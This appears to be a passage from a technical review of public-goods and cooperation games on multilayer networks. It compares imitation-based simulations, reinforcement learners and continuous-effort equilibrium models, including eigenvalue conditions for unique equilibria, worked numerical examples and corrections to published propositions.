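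On networks, players can link games only with partners they meet in both layers. Basak and Sengupta used the same benefits and costs on two random regular layers with 100 players. When the layers were identical and each player had only four neighbours, cooperation reached 94.8 per cent in game one and 80.6 per cent in game two even without linking. With more neighbours, cooperation in game two declined unless players could link the games.

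Partial overlap could make linking harmful. With 20 neighbours per layer, overall cooperation first fell and then rose as the overlap, ω, increased, and it exceeded the level without overlap only when ω was above about 0.7. At that overlap, more than 16 of a player's 20 neighbours in one layer are also neighbours in the other. In the public-goods simulations, a clear benefit required an overlap of about 0.25.

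At intermediate overlap, players evolved strategies that were less likely to return cooperation from either shared or unshared neighbours. Each player had one strategy for shared neighbours and another for the rest, and imitators copied both together. A poor strategy for one kind of neighbour could therefore spread along with a good one for the other, which may explain part of the decline.

Linking also spreads the effects of mistakes. Basak and Sengupta let players misremember what their partners had done in game one but remember game two perfectly. As errors became more common, cooperation in game two fell from 83 to 61 per cent with linked strategies, but stayed at about 85 per cent with separate ones. When errors affected both games with a probability above about 0.3, cooperation soon disappeared with or without linking.

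The order of updating also affected which strategies evolved. When players changed their strategy in one layer at a time, they learned to cooperate if the partner had just done the same thing in both games, even if that was to defect. Someone who always defected in both games would meet constant cooperation, but a player who changes one layer at a time must first defect in just one game. The others respond by defecting in both, so the new defector earns less than they do and is unlikely to be copied. When players could change both layers at once, cooperation remained high, but this strategy did not evolve. Players instead cooperated about half the time after a defection in either game or both.

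Basak and Sengupta leave the public-goods game as an open question. Retaliation is harder to target in a group because everyone shares the pool. If one member of a group of five stops contributing at r = 3 to punish a free-rider, the free-rider loses 0.6, but so does each member who still contributes. Linking games could then also hurt contributors in a second group who had nothing to do with the original defection.

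### Players who learn from their own experience

In reinforcement learning, players learn by trial and error instead of by imitation, as *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes it. In Q-learning, the most common form in these studies, a player estimates how rewarding each action is in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. The player usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

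No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine reinforcement learners in public-goods games on two or more layers. The closest work uses either a different game or a single layer. In *The guidance of neutral human populations maintains cooperation* (2025), reinforcement learners play the prisoner's dilemma on a two-layer coupled network, and having two subpopulations increased cooperation. *Cooperative behavior under the influence of multiple experienced guiders* also studies the prisoner's dilemma. Guides in an upper layer learn by reinforcement, while players in a lower layer imitate others and gradually take account of the guides.

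Studies of public-goods games without multiple layers give reason to doubt that the multilayer results would hold for players who learn by reinforcement. In *Synergistic effects of adaptive reward and reinforcement learning*, cooperation collapsed under Q-learning alone, and players needed additional rewards to sustain it. Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, combined learning with reputation and found much more cooperation, but no large clusters of cooperators. Overlap between layers helps players who imitate others because it lets clusters of cooperators match across layers, so it may matter much less for players who learn to cooperate without forming such clusters.

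How players learn can even reverse the benefit of a local network. *Algorithmic learning in local and global public goods games* compares Q-learners in a local and a global repeated game. They mostly learned to cooperate if others did and to punish defection moderately, and they coordinated on this more easily in the global game. Cooperation was therefore higher in the global game, whereas under imitation it is higher in the local one.

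A multilayer version would also have to specify what players learn from. If players learned separately in each layer, using only that layer's payoffs and events, the layers would not affect each other. If they learned from their total income instead, changes in one layer would make it harder to tell which action had earned more in another. Players who could see what others did in every layer might learn to link the games, as the players of Donahue and colleagues did. These three designs could produce different results on the same pair of networks, so any finding that several layers help learners would need testing under more than one design.

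## How do models with continuous effort treat several networks?

In the standard public-goods game, a player's best response is to give either nothing or everything. Economists mostly study goods whose benefit levels off as contributions rise, such as security or the results of trying out a new seed. The best response is then an amount of effort that depends on how much the player's neighbours already provide. Players in these models don't copy each other. Researchers look for the Nash equilibria, the states in which no player could gain by changing its own effort, and ask whether there is one or several. Adding a second layer can turn a single equilibrium into several, or several into one.

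### From benefit and cost to a best response

Suppose that player i chooses an effort x_i of zero or more and receives the payoff

b_i(x_i + Σ g_ij·x_j) − c_i·x_i

The sum runs over the other players j, g_ij is the weight that j's effort has for i, and c_i is the cost of a unit of effort. The benefit b_i rises with the total effort that player i experiences, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Player i gains by doing more as long as the next unit adds more than c_i to the benefit, and stops at the total where the two are equal. Call that total q_i, the player's target. The neighbours supply part of it and the player makes up the rest:

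x_i = max(0, q_i − Σ g_ij·x_j)

A player contributes nothing when the neighbours already supply the whole target. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) uses the benefit 1 − e^(−z) for a total effort z, so the marginal benefit is e^(−z). At a cost of 1/e, or about 0.37, per unit of effort, the target is 1. If Ana's only neighbour gives 0.6 and the weight on their link is 0.5, Ana receives 0.3 and gives 0.7.

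Positive weights make efforts substitutes, so a player does less when its neighbours do more. Weights can also be negative, which makes efforts complements. For example, a firm that improves its locks may send burglars next door, and the neighbour then has to spend more to be as safe as before.

### Free-riding on neighbours

Free-riding is most pronounced when a neighbour's effort is worth exactly as much as one's own, so that all weights are 1. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) showed in *Public goods in networks* that every network then has an equilibrium in which some players provide the good and the others give nothing. If all targets are equal, the providers form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two providers are linked and every other player is linked to at least one provider.

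A star with three leaves has two such equilibria. Either the hub gives 1 and the leaves give nothing, or each leaf gives 1 and the hub gives nothing. With the benefit and cost above, the four payoffs total 2.16 if the hub provides and 1.74 if the leaves do, because three people then contribute when the hub alone could have supplied everyone.

The arrangement in which only the hub contributes takes less effort, but it is fragile. If the hub lowers its effort from 1 to 0.9, each leaf gives 0.1. The hub then receives 0.3 from the leaves and wants to give only 0.7, so the leaves give still more. When the leaves provide instead, the hub receives three times its target, so it still gives nothing if one leaf gives slightly less.

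Bramoullé and Kranton also found that a new link can make people worse off overall, because those who gain access to someone else's effort have less incentive to provide their own. When both hubs provide effort in two of these stars, the eight players get a total payoff of 4.32. If a new link joins the hubs, they can no longer both provide effort in equilibrium. In the best remaining equilibrium, one hub and the other hub's three leaves provide effort, and the total falls to 3.94.

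### When is there only one equilibrium?

If neighbours' efforts are imperfect substitutes, there may be a single equilibrium. Naghizadeh and Liu give an example with two players whose targets are both 1. When the other player's effort has a weight of 1/2, the only equilibrium is for each to give 2/3. When the weight is 2, there are three equilibria: one player gives 1 and the other nothing, the reverse, or both give 1/3.

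The weight determines whether Ana's and Ben's responses to a change shrink or grow. At a weight of 1/2, if Ana gives 0.1 more, Ben gives 0.05 less, and Ana then makes up for 0.025 of that, so the adjustments die out. At a weight of 2, Ben would give 0.2 less and Ana would then give 0.4 more, and so on until one of them contributes nothing.

In larger networks, the smallest eigenvalue of the link matrix G (the table of all the weights) measures this echo. A number λ is an eigenvalue of G if, for some nonzero pattern of changes in effort, the weighted sum of each player's neighbours' changes equals λ times the player's own change. For two players linked with weight g, raising one player's effort and lowering the other's by the same amount gives λ = −g. If the weights are symmetric, the smallest eigenvalue is negative whenever any players are linked.

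Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, proved that with symmetric links there is only one equilibrium if

λ_min(G) > −1

(They write the strength of the links as a separate factor δ, so in their notation the bound is −1/δ.) Their proof replaces the many separate choices with a single function,

Σ q_i·x_i − ½ Σ x_i² − ½ Σ g_ij·x_i·x_j

where the last sum counts each pair in both orders. If one player adjusts its effort to make this function as large as possible, while the others stay put, it arrives at exactly its best response. When λ_min is above −1 the function is shaped like a dome, with one summit, and the summit is the only equilibrium.

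For a particular set of targets, the condition is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not always necessary. In the star with three leaves and weights of 0.8, λ_min is −1.39, yet with equal targets there is only one equilibrium, in which the leaves give 1 and the hub gives nothing. If the hub's target rises to 2, there are several equilibria, including one where the hub gives 2 and the leaves give nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu completed the theorem by proving that, with symmetric links, the equilibrium is unique for every possible set of targets if and only if λ_min is above −1. With one-way or unequal links, the part of I + G that covers only the players in a group must have a positive determinant for every possible group, where I is the identity matrix. For two players, this means g₁₂·g₂₁ < 1.

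The lowest eigenvalue, λ_min, depends on how links are arranged as well as how many there are. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players in which every player has three links. In the first, the players form two sides of three and each player is linked to everyone on the other side, so λ_min = −3 at weight 1. The second is a prism, made of two triangles with matching corners linked, and has λ_min = −2. At a weight of 0.4, the prism has one equilibrium, in which everyone gives 0.45. The two-sided network also has equilibria in which one side provides all the effort. In the prism, two of a player's three neighbours are linked to each other, so they share the adjustment when the player changes its effort.

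### One effort felt through two layers

*United We Fall* (Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh, 2024) extends this theory to two layers with link matrices G₁ and G₂. It proposes two games. In the "multiplex" game, each player makes a single effort that affects others through both layers. In the "multilayer" game, each player makes a separate effort in each layer. These names can confuse readers who know the simulations, because Battiston, Perc and Latora (2017) used "multiplex" for simulations in which players had a separate strategy in each layer. The terms "single-effort" and "separate-effort" avoid this ambiguity.

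In the single-effort game a share κ of the neighbours' influence comes through layer one and the rest through layer two. The best response is the one derived above, with the combined matrix

κG₁ + (1 − κ)G₂

so the game is an ordinary one-layer game on a weighted average of the layers. The difficulty is to predict its equilibria from what is known about each layer separately.

Combining layers can remove surplus equilibria. In one example, three players each have a target of 1, and all weights are 1. Layer one links player 2 to players 1 and 3, and layer two links players 1 and 3 to each other.

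| Links in force | λ_min | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Layer one alone | −1.41 | Player 2 gives 1 and the others nothing; or players 1 and 3 give 1 each and player 2 nothing |
| Layer two alone | −1 | Player 2 gives 1; players 1 and 3 give 1 between them, in any split |
| Both layers, κ = ½ | −0.5 | Everyone gives 0.5 |
| Layer one at half weight, layer two empty | −0.71 | Players 1 and 3 give 1 each and player 2 nothing |
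| Both layers at full weight | −1 | The three give 1 between them, in any split |

Each layer has several equilibria, but their equally weighted combination has only one. The last two rows show that this is mostly due to the averaging. Halving the weights of layer one leaves a single equilibrium even if the second layer is empty, while adding the layers without halving does not. The link between players 1 and 3 changes who contributes. It lets them share the work, so player 2 no longer free-rides.

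Combining layers can also create a second equilibrium when each layer alone has only one. In Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh's example, two players have targets of 1 and 0.5. In layer one, player 2's effort has a weight of 4 for player 1, while player 1's effort has a weight of 0.2 for player 2. In layer two, player 1's effort has a weight of 1 for player 2, while player 2's effort has a weight of 0 for player 1.

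| | Weight for player 1 | Weight for player 2 | Product | Equilibrium efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer one | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) |
| Layer two | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Both, κ = ½ | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | (0, 0.5) or (1, 0) |

Player 1 depends heavily on player 2 in one layer, and player 2 depends on player 1 in the other. Averaging the layers creates a strong loop that neither layer has on its own. This can happen only with unequal or one-way links. If the links are symmetric and each layer has one equilibrium for every set of targets, then so does any weighted average of the layers.

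### Tests based on each layer's eigenvalues

That leaves the case in which one symmetric layer passes the test and the other does not. Proposition 3 of Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh is a condition under which the sound layer prevails. After some rearrangement it reads

(1 − κ)(1 + λ_max(G₂)) < κ(1 + λ_min(G₁))

where λ_max, the largest eigenvalue, is a measure of how densely a layer is connected. The second layer must be weak enough, or count for little enough, to amount to a small disturbance of the first. With κ = 0.9 and λ_min(G₁) = −0.5, for example, λ_max(G₂) has to be below 3.5. At κ = ½ the condition can never hold, because λ_max is never negative and λ_min never positive.

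Proposition 3, as printed, is also too broad. Suppose six players have no links in layer one, each has a link of weight −1 to every other player in layer two, and κ = 0.75. The condition holds, since λ_max(G₂) is 1 and the limit is 2. But each player wants to give 1 plus a quarter of the other five players' total, which is more than their average, so efforts grow without limit and there is no equilibrium. The proof uses the largest eigenvalue to measure the full strength of layer two, but with complements the smallest eigenvalue can be larger in absolute value. The proposition does hold for substitutes.

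A simpler test works for both. The smallest eigenvalue of a sum of symmetric matrices is never below the sum of their smallest eigenvalues, so one equilibrium is certain if

κ·λ_min(G₁) + (1 − κ)·λ_min(G₂) > −1

Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh use this inequality in their appendix to show that games of complements have an equilibrium. It is also less restrictive than Proposition 3. In the example with κ = 0.9, it allows λ_min(G₂) to be as low as −5.5.

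Proposition 4 covers the opposite outcome. A single equilibrium is not assured if

|λ_min(G₂)| ≥ (1 + κ·λ_max(G₁)) / (1 − κ)

The two-sided network of six players, with λ_min = −3, therefore spoils an equal combination with any symmetric layer whose λ_max is at most 1. Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh interpret this as the rebounds in one layer working against the connectivity of the other, and suggest that a policymaker could strengthen connections in one layer to steady the combined network. But stronger connections may not help. If layer one is a copy of the same two-sided network, its λ_max is 3 and Proposition 4 no longer applies, yet the combination is still the two-sided network, with λ_min = −3. More links help if they join players on the same side, as the link between players 1 and 3 does in the three-player example. Bramoullé and colleagues proved that adding links between the sides never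 raises the smallest eigenvalue.

The two propositions leave many cases undecided, including the three-player example, where direct calculation gives −0.5. For a network small enough to compute, it is easier to average the layers and find the eigenvalue.

### A separate effort in each layer

In the separate-effort game a firm might decide both how much to spend on its own security and how much information about attacks to share. Each layer has its own benefit, cost and target. Efforts can also spill over between layers: the matrix G₁₂ contains the weights that efforts in layer two have for benefits in layer one, and G₂₁ the weights in the other direction. The best response in layer one is

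x_i = max(0, q_i − spillovers within layer one − spillovers from layer two)

and similarly for layer two. One can treat the game as a single network in which every person appears twice. The formula is exact if cross-layer spillovers run only between different people. If Ana's security spending raised the value of her own information sharing, she would take that gain into account, and the formula omits it.

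Without cross-layer spillovers, the layers are two unrelated games, and uniqueness is harder to guarantee with separate efforts than with a single effort. Under Proposition 5, the whole game fails the uniqueness test if one layer fails it, even if the other layer passes. The three players in the earlier example would have an equilibrium for every combination of layer one's equilibria with layer two's, instead of the single outcome they reach with one effort.

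Two sound layers can fail together as well. The second part of Proposition 5 expresses this through the condition

det(I + G₁ − G₁₂(I + G₂)⁻¹G₂₁) ≤ 0

The last term is the feedback from layer one through layer two and back. In the simplest case, there are only two links: Ben's effort in layer two affects Ana in layer one with weight a, and her effort in layer one affects him in layer two with weight b. The determinant is then 1 − ab, and uniqueness fails once ab reaches 1, just as for two players in one layer.

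If spillovers run in only one direction, there is no feedback between the layers. By Proposition 6, the game then has a unique equilibrium for every set of targets if and only if each layer does, no matter how strong the spillovers are. The equilibrium in the layer that receives no spillovers doesn't depend on the other layer. Its efforts only raise or lower the other layer's targets, and that layer has a unique equilibrium for any targets.

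Proposition 7 allows spillovers in both directions when each layer is a sound game of complements. It requires that

‖(I + G₁)⁻¹‖·‖G₁₂‖ < 1 and ‖(I + G₂)⁻¹‖·‖G₂₁‖ < 1

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The first factor in each product is how much a layer amplifies a disturbance, and the second is how much disturbance arrives from the other layer. Suppose two players have targets of 1 and weights of −0.5 for each other in both layers. Each layer amplifies a disturbance by at most 2, so the cross-layer weights between the players must be below 0.5 in absolute value. Each effort is 2 without spillover, 4 with cross-layer weights of −0.25, and 10 with weights of −0.4. At −0.5 there is no equilibrium.

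Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh add that uniqueness is not assured when the cross-layer links are stronger than this, but that does not follow. Proposition 6 still applies to one-way spillovers of any strength. More generally, uniqueness is guaranteed whenever the product of the two quantities in Proposition 7 is below 1, because a disturbance has to cross to the other layer and back before it can reinforce itself.

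### Two meanings of stability

By Proposition 8, a game that passes the uniqueness test has a "strongly stable" equilibrium, which means that a slight change in targets or weights moves the equilibrium only slightly and creates no other equilibrium close by. Bramoullé and colleagues instead call an equilibrium stable if gradual best responses lead back to it after a small change in players' efforts, with the game itself unchanged. When links are symmetric, a unique equilibrium is stable in both senses.

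When links are one-way, a proof that there is only one equilibrium does not show that people would reach it. Suppose player 1 depends on player 2, player 2 on player 3 and player 3 on player 1, each with a weight of 3 and a target of 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to give 0.25, and it is strongly stable. Yet after a small nudge, the players' responses to one another swing more and more widely and never settle.

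An equilibrium can also be stable when the targets change but unstable when the efforts do. In the two-player game with weights of 2, the equilibrium in which both players give 1/3 is strongly stable, because it shifts only a little when the targets change a little. It is one of three equilibria, which contradicts Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh's remark that an equilibrium with everyone active is stable only if it is unique. But if the efforts change slightly, one player ends up doing everything. Bramoullé and colleagues show more generally that, with symmetric links, equal targets and λ_min below −1, at least one player gives nothing in every equilibrium that survives a small change in efforts.

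### Tests on random and real networks

Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh tested Propositions 3 and 4 on random networks with one-way links, which the proofs do not cover. They generated 5,000 networks for each size from three to eight players, with weights between −1 and 1 in layer one and between −s and s in layer two, and kept those where layer one had a single equilibrium. With a weak second layer (s = 0.125), Proposition 3 was most reliable in small networks. They state that these runs used κ = ½, but Proposition 3's condition cannot hold at that value, so this test must have used another. Their printed counterexample uses κ = 0.75.

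With a strong second layer (s = 4), Proposition 4 correctly identified games without assured uniqueness, especially in large networks, but labelling every game with this layer "not assured" would have been right nearly every time. After κ halves them, the second layer's weights lie between −2 and 2. If we ignore the much weaker first layer, about one in five pairs of players then has a loop of strength above 1. Eight players form 28 pairs, so the chance that none has such a loop is about 0.2 per cent.

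For the separate-effort game, they paired each of six five-player first layers with 1,000 second layers. Equilibria were less often unique when the cross-layer weights were larger. Very weak spillovers (weights of at most 0.05) reduced uniqueness about as little as one-way spillovers did, and layers with a higher smallest eigenvalue kept a unique equilibrium under stronger spillovers.

They also used data on contacts among Copenhagen students and on people with both Friendfeed and Twitter accounts. From each data set they drew 600 communities, of 30 and 50 people, and calculated the determinant of I + G for the single-effort game. In Copenhagen, negative determinants appeared when Facebook friendships had the most influence and could disappear as calls and texts gained influence. But every Facebook link had a weight of 1, whereas calls were weighted in proportion to the longest call in the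 data, so shifting influence towards calls mostly weakened the links. A positive determinant also does not establish that an equilibrium is unique. For example, two separate pairs of players with link weights of 2 have a combined determinant of 9, but each pair has three equilibria.

### When total effort is limited

In the models so far, a player could add effort in one layer without reducing it in another. But people have limited time and money, and such a limit links the layers even without spillovers between them. *Constrained public goods in networks* (Allouch and King, 2019) studies caps on provision within a single network. *Games on Multiplex Networks* (Zenou and Zhou, 2024) instead gives each player a fixed total T_i to divide among all layers. The player's utility is a weighted sum, across layers, of the logarithm of the effort it experiences in each layer.

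Suppose that there are two equally valued layers and that neighbours supply S₁ in layer one and S₂ in layer two. The player does best by making the totals in the two layers equal, as far as the limit allows, and so puts into layer one

x = (T + S₂ − S₁)/2

If the neighbours supply one more unit in layer one, the player withdraws only half a unit there and moves that half to layer two, where its other neighbours can benefit. Without the limit, the player would withdraw the whole unit.

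This damping also weakens the condition for a single equilibrium. Zenou and Zhou show that it is enough for every layer to pass the eigenvalue test separately, but a weaker condition is enough for two layers. If the two layers have equal value, only the average of their link matrices has to pass, which is also the condition for the single-effort game at κ = ½. The three players from the earlier example meet this condition. With one unit of effort each, players 1 and 3 put two thirds into layer one and one third into layer two, and player 2 puts everything into layer two. This is their only equilibrium, whereas they had infinitely many when they chose separate efforts for each layer without a limit on the total.

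Players still divide their effort inefficiently between layers. Where everyone has the same number of links d within a layer and each link has weight φ, players put effort into a layer in proportion to its value divided by 1 + φd. The group would do best if they divided effort in proportion to value alone. For example, if two equally valued layers have two and four links per player and φ = 0.25, players put 57 per cent of their effort into the sparser layer when 50 per cent would be best, because they disregard what their neighbours would gain in the denser one. Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, found that a competitive market can allocate goods efficiently despite such spillovers if all the networks are regular in this way or all layers have the same links.

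### Whom should a planner help?

A planner could raise a player's total T, for instance with extra income or free time, or subsidise one layer by supplying part of what the player would otherwise have to contribute there. Zenou and Zhou simulated both policies for five players and three equally valued layers, with player 1 as the hub of a star in layer one. In the first two cases below, layer two is a ring and layer three links everybody. In the last case, layer one is a local public good, layer two is a private good with no links, and layer three is a public good that everyone shares fully. The table shows how much the sum of utilities rises per unit of help.

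| Case | More total effort: hub | More total effort: another player | Layer-one subsidy: hub | Layer-one subsidy: another player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.82 | 0.40–0.44 | 1.38 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Substitutes | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Local, private and global goods | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

When efforts are substitutes, the best person to help depends on the kind of help. Extra time is best given to the hub, who spreads it over all three layers, which benefits everyone else. Giving the hub a subsidy for layer one brings no overall gain, because the hub cuts its own effort in the star by 0.90 per unit of subsidy and the four leaves together lose slightly more than the hub gains.

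In the case with a private and a global good, who receives extra income makes no difference. Everyone ends up with the same utility, and a transfer between players changes nobody's consumption, because contributions to the shared good adjust to offset it. This holds only while all players contribute to every good and the global good benefits them all equally. The effect of a subsidy for the local good does depend on who receives it. When the hub gets one unit, it withdraws 1.19, but the leaves have to add 1.04 in total, so only about 0.14 becomes available for the other goods. A unit given to a leaf frees 0.57.

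With complements, the hub is the best target for both policies, partly because its neighbours' efforts harm it, so it starts out worst off, and a sum of logarithms gives most weight to those who have least. Zenou and Zhou point out that some welfare results may change if utility is the exponential of this sum, even though everyone's choices stay the same. *Games on Multiplex Networks* (Zenou and Zhou, 2026), the published version, stresses that single-layer models can lead to sharply different predictions. A planner who saw only the star would not see where the hub puts the effort it withdraws from that layer.

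## Why do binary and continuous-effort models reach different conclusions?

In most of the simulations, players give all or nothing, the benefit grows in proportion to contributions, and players copy neighbours who earn more. In the economic models, players choose any amount of effort, the benefit levels off, and players work out their best response. Comparing the two literatures directly cannot show which of these differences matters, because all three change at once. Models that combine the features in other ways suggest that the shape of the benefit and the way players revise their choices matter most. The freedom to give an intermediate amount has little effect by itself.

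### Why smaller contributions do not help

Suppose that each member of a group of G can contribute any amount x between 0 and 1. If the other members contribute X in total, a player earns

r(x + X)/G − x

Each extra unit of x changes this payoff by r/G − 1, regardless of what others give. When r is below G, the payoff falls as x rises, so the best choice is zero. Allowing intermediate contributions only adds options that are worse than giving nothing. At r = 3.75 in groups of five, a player who gives 0.1 to each of its five groups loses 0.125, and one who gives a full unit to each loses 1.25.

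The cooperators that survive at r = 3.75 in the simulations therefore depend on imitation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whether imitators give more when they can choose the amount. Their players had equal numbers of links and followed the death-birth rule, occasionally giving slightly more or less than the neighbour they had copied. Contributions rose to the maximum if r exceeded G²/(G + 2) and fell to zero otherwise. For groups of five, this threshold is 3.57, which equals r* for all-or-nothing choices under the same rule.

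The thresholds agree because payoff gaps in the linear game scale with the difference in contributions. *The maintenance of cooperation in multiplex networks with limited and partible resources* (Li, Shen and Jiang, 2017) compares a player's payoff with that of its neighbours, who all give equal amounts. If everyone has k links and the network has no short loops, a player who gives more than its neighbours earns more than they do only when r exceeds (k + 1)²/(k − 1). With four links this is 8.33, the value for a lone cooperator on the lattice. Giving only slightly more narrows the payoff gap but does not change who earns more.

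Under the Fermi rule, letting players contribute intermediate amounts might reduce cooperation. If contributions differ only slightly, payoffs barely affect who copies whom, so the relevant threshold is not r_c but r*, which is 5 on a large regular network. At r = 4 and K = 0.5, clusters of all-or-nothing cooperators can survive, but contributions that change in small steps should decline to zero. Running both versions on the same lattice would test this.

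### What a levelling-off benefit changes

Now suppose that every member receives a benefit B(z) from a total contribution z, and that each unit costs its contributor 1. In one example, Luo and colleagues use

B(z) = 10(1 − e^(−z))

The first small contribution to an empty pool returns almost ten times the amount given to the player who makes it, so a player would contribute without copying anyone. As the pool grows, the return on the next unit falls. If all five members give the same amount x, that return is 10e^(−5x), and best responders stop when it equals 1, which happens when each gives about 0.46.

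Imitators stop at a different point. Under the death-birth rule, the condition of Luo and colleagues becomes

(1 + 2/G)·B′(Gx) = 1

where B′ is the benefit of the next unit. In groups of five, imitators thus behave as if each unit returned 1.4 times as much to them as it does. On a network, players who give more tend to have neighbours who also give more, because they got their strategies from the same source. The group as a whole would do best to count the benefit to all five members, which means multiplying B′ by 5.

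| | Multiplier of B′ | Linear game: give everything when r exceeds | Levelling-off example: each gives | Payoff per group in that example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responders | 1 | 5 | 0.46 | 8.54 |
| Imitators, death-birth rule | 1.4 | 3.57 | 0.53 | 8.76 |
| Best for the group | 5 | 1 | 0.78 | 9.02 |

In the levelling-off example, best responders obtain about 95 per cent of the highest possible payoff, so imitation adds little. In the linear game at r = 4, imitators obtain the highest possible payoff, while best responders get nothing. The same multiplier of 1.4 therefore matters far more when the benefit is linear.

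Without a network, imitation does not raise the multiplier. In a tutorial on the website EvoLudo, pairs meet at random, and a player who contributes x when their partner contributes y earns B(x + y) − C(x). Contributions that evolve in small steps stop changing where B′(2x) = C′(x). The same condition holds when two players contribute equal amounts and each is responding optimally to the other.

If the benefit rises steeply around a threshold, the starting level of contributions also matters. Luo and colleagues found that contributions could then collapse or settle at an intermediate level. For example, suppose the benefit to a group of five is 2/(1 + e^(−5(z − 2.5))), where z is the group's total contribution, so that most of the benefit arrives when the total reaches about 2.5. Imitators who start above 0.40 each settle at 0.60, and those who start lower end up giving nothing. Best responders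 who adjust gradually settle at 0.58 if they start above 0.42, and otherwise also end up giving nothing.

### When the benefit goes only to others

A levelling-off benefit does not motivate best responders if contributors receive none of it. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied such a game, building on a 1999 model by Killingback and co-workers. A player who invests x while its partner invests y earns

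8(1 − e^(−y)) − 0.7x

Investing more only lowers a player's own payoff, so a player who chooses the best response to the others invests nothing. Players who copy others in a randomly mixed population also end up investing nothing. But on a lattice of 70 by 70 players, where each player copied the most successful of its eight neighbours, the average investment rose from below 0.0001 to about 1.05. At that level, players earned about 80 per cent of the maximum, which they would have reached if everyone had invested 2.44.

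High investors did well because they clustered together, so the result depended on small neighbourhoods. With 80 neighbours, the average investment fell to about 0.6, and with 120 it was about 0.04. Investment also collapsed when the area in which players interacted differed enough from the area in which they looked for someone to copy. Repetition can also support investment. *The continuous prisoner's dilemma and the evolution of cooperation through reciprocal altruism* (Killingback and Doebeli, 2002) studied a repeated game in which players can change their investment each round.

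How replacement works can decide the outcome even when the game and the available choices stay the same. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, arranged 1,000 groups in a ring. A player with cooperation level x who met one with level y earned 2.5y − x, and neighbouring groups played the same game using their average cooperation levels. Successful groups could split in two, with one half replacing a neighbouring group.

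When the new half replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared, even without selection against it inside the groups. When it replaced the neighbour with the lowest payoff, cooperation could persist despite such selection. Ispolatov and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs selection among neighbours but not across the whole population. The intermediate levels in their model reflect a balance between what happens inside groups and between them, whereas when the benefit levels off, they reflect a preferred amount.

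### One provider is enough

In a best-shot game, players give all or nothing, but one provider in a neighbourhood is enough. Suppose a player receives 1 if it or any neighbour provides, and providing reduces its payoff by 0.4. In equilibrium, no two providers are linked, because either would gain 0.4 by stopping. Every other player has a neighbour that provides, because otherwise it would gain 0.6 by providing. The providers therefore form a maximal independent set, as in the equilibria that Bramoullé and Kranton found for continuous effort.

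With six players in a ring, there are five such equilibria. In three of them, two players on opposite sides provide, and in the other two, every other player does. With continuous effort and a target of 1, everyone could also give one third. Players limited to all or nothing can't share the effort this way, but some of them still provide.

When players imitate only neighbours who earn more, provision dies out on any connected network unless everyone provides from the start. A provider earns 0.6, while a neighbour who provides nothing earns 1, so providers copy free-riders but no one copies a provider. Best responders can keep supplying the good at costs that do not depend on r and that would make imitators abandon it.

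Players who can invest any amount may also end up close to a best-shot game. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, found that populations of equal investors often split into high and low investors. EvoLudo's tutorial shows that this can happen when the cost of each further unit falls quickly enough. One example is a game in which pairs receive a benefit of 6s − 1.4s² from a combined investment s, and investing x between 0 and 1 costs 4.56x − 1.6x².

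Imitators in a mixed population first approach an investment of 0.6, where each earns 3.02. But against partners who invest 0.6, someone who invests 1 earns 3.06 and someone who invests nothing earns 3.10. The population therefore splits until about 59 per cent invest 1 and the rest invest nothing, which lowers the average payoff to 2.69. Two best responders also split, with one investing 1 and the other nothing.

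The table brings together the effects of choice, benefit and revision.

| Choices | Benefit | Best responders | Imitators on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Linear, r = 3.75, groups of five | Nobody contributes | Some cooperators can survive |
| Any amount | Linear, r = 3.75, groups of five | Nobody contributes | Everyone gives the maximum under the death-birth rule |
| Any amount | Levels off and includes the contributor | Each gives 0.46 | Each gives 0.53 under the death-birth rule |
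| Any amount | Levels off but goes only to others | Nobody invests | Average investment of about 1.05 |
| All or nothing | One provider is enough | A maximal independent set provides | Provision dies out |

Imitators cooperate more than best responders when a contributor's own return is too small to justify contributing, provided that contributors can cluster. They cooperate less in the best-shot game because they see that free-riders earn more and ignore what would happen if nobody provided the good.

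The models also differ in how they form groups. In the economic models, a player benefits from its own effort and that of its neighbours. In the simulations, it also shares in the pool of each neighbour's group, which can remove some equilibria. For example, suppose the network is a star with three leaves, a total contribution of z gives a benefit of 1 − e^(−z), and each unit contributed costs 0.37. In the economic model's equilibria, either the hub gives 1 or each leaf does. If players instead give the same amount to every group they belong to and pay for each contribution, only the hub equilibrium remains. Three contributing leaves would put 3 units into the hub's group, where another unit is worth only 0.05 to each leaf, so each would cut back.

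### Why best responders treat layers separately

Suppose that a player chooses an effort x₁ in layer one and x₂ in layer two, and that its total payoff is

π₁(x₁) + π₂(x₂)

Each part also depends on what others do in that layer. If efforts do not spill over between layers and the player has no limit on its total effort, changing x₁ does not affect π₂, so the best x₁ is the same however much the player earns in layer two. This holds even if extra income matters less to richer players, as long as they know what their choices will earn, because the choice that gives the highest total is still the best.

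In the separate-effort game of Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh, the two layers' payoffs have weights κ and 1 − κ. Without spillovers, these weights don't affect best responses as long as both are positive. For example, a player who gives layer one nine times the weight of layer two makes the same choices as one who weights them equally.

Imitators who compare total payoffs may copy a neighbour's choice in layer one because of what that neighbour earned in layer two. A best responder would not need to know the neighbour's payoff in either layer.

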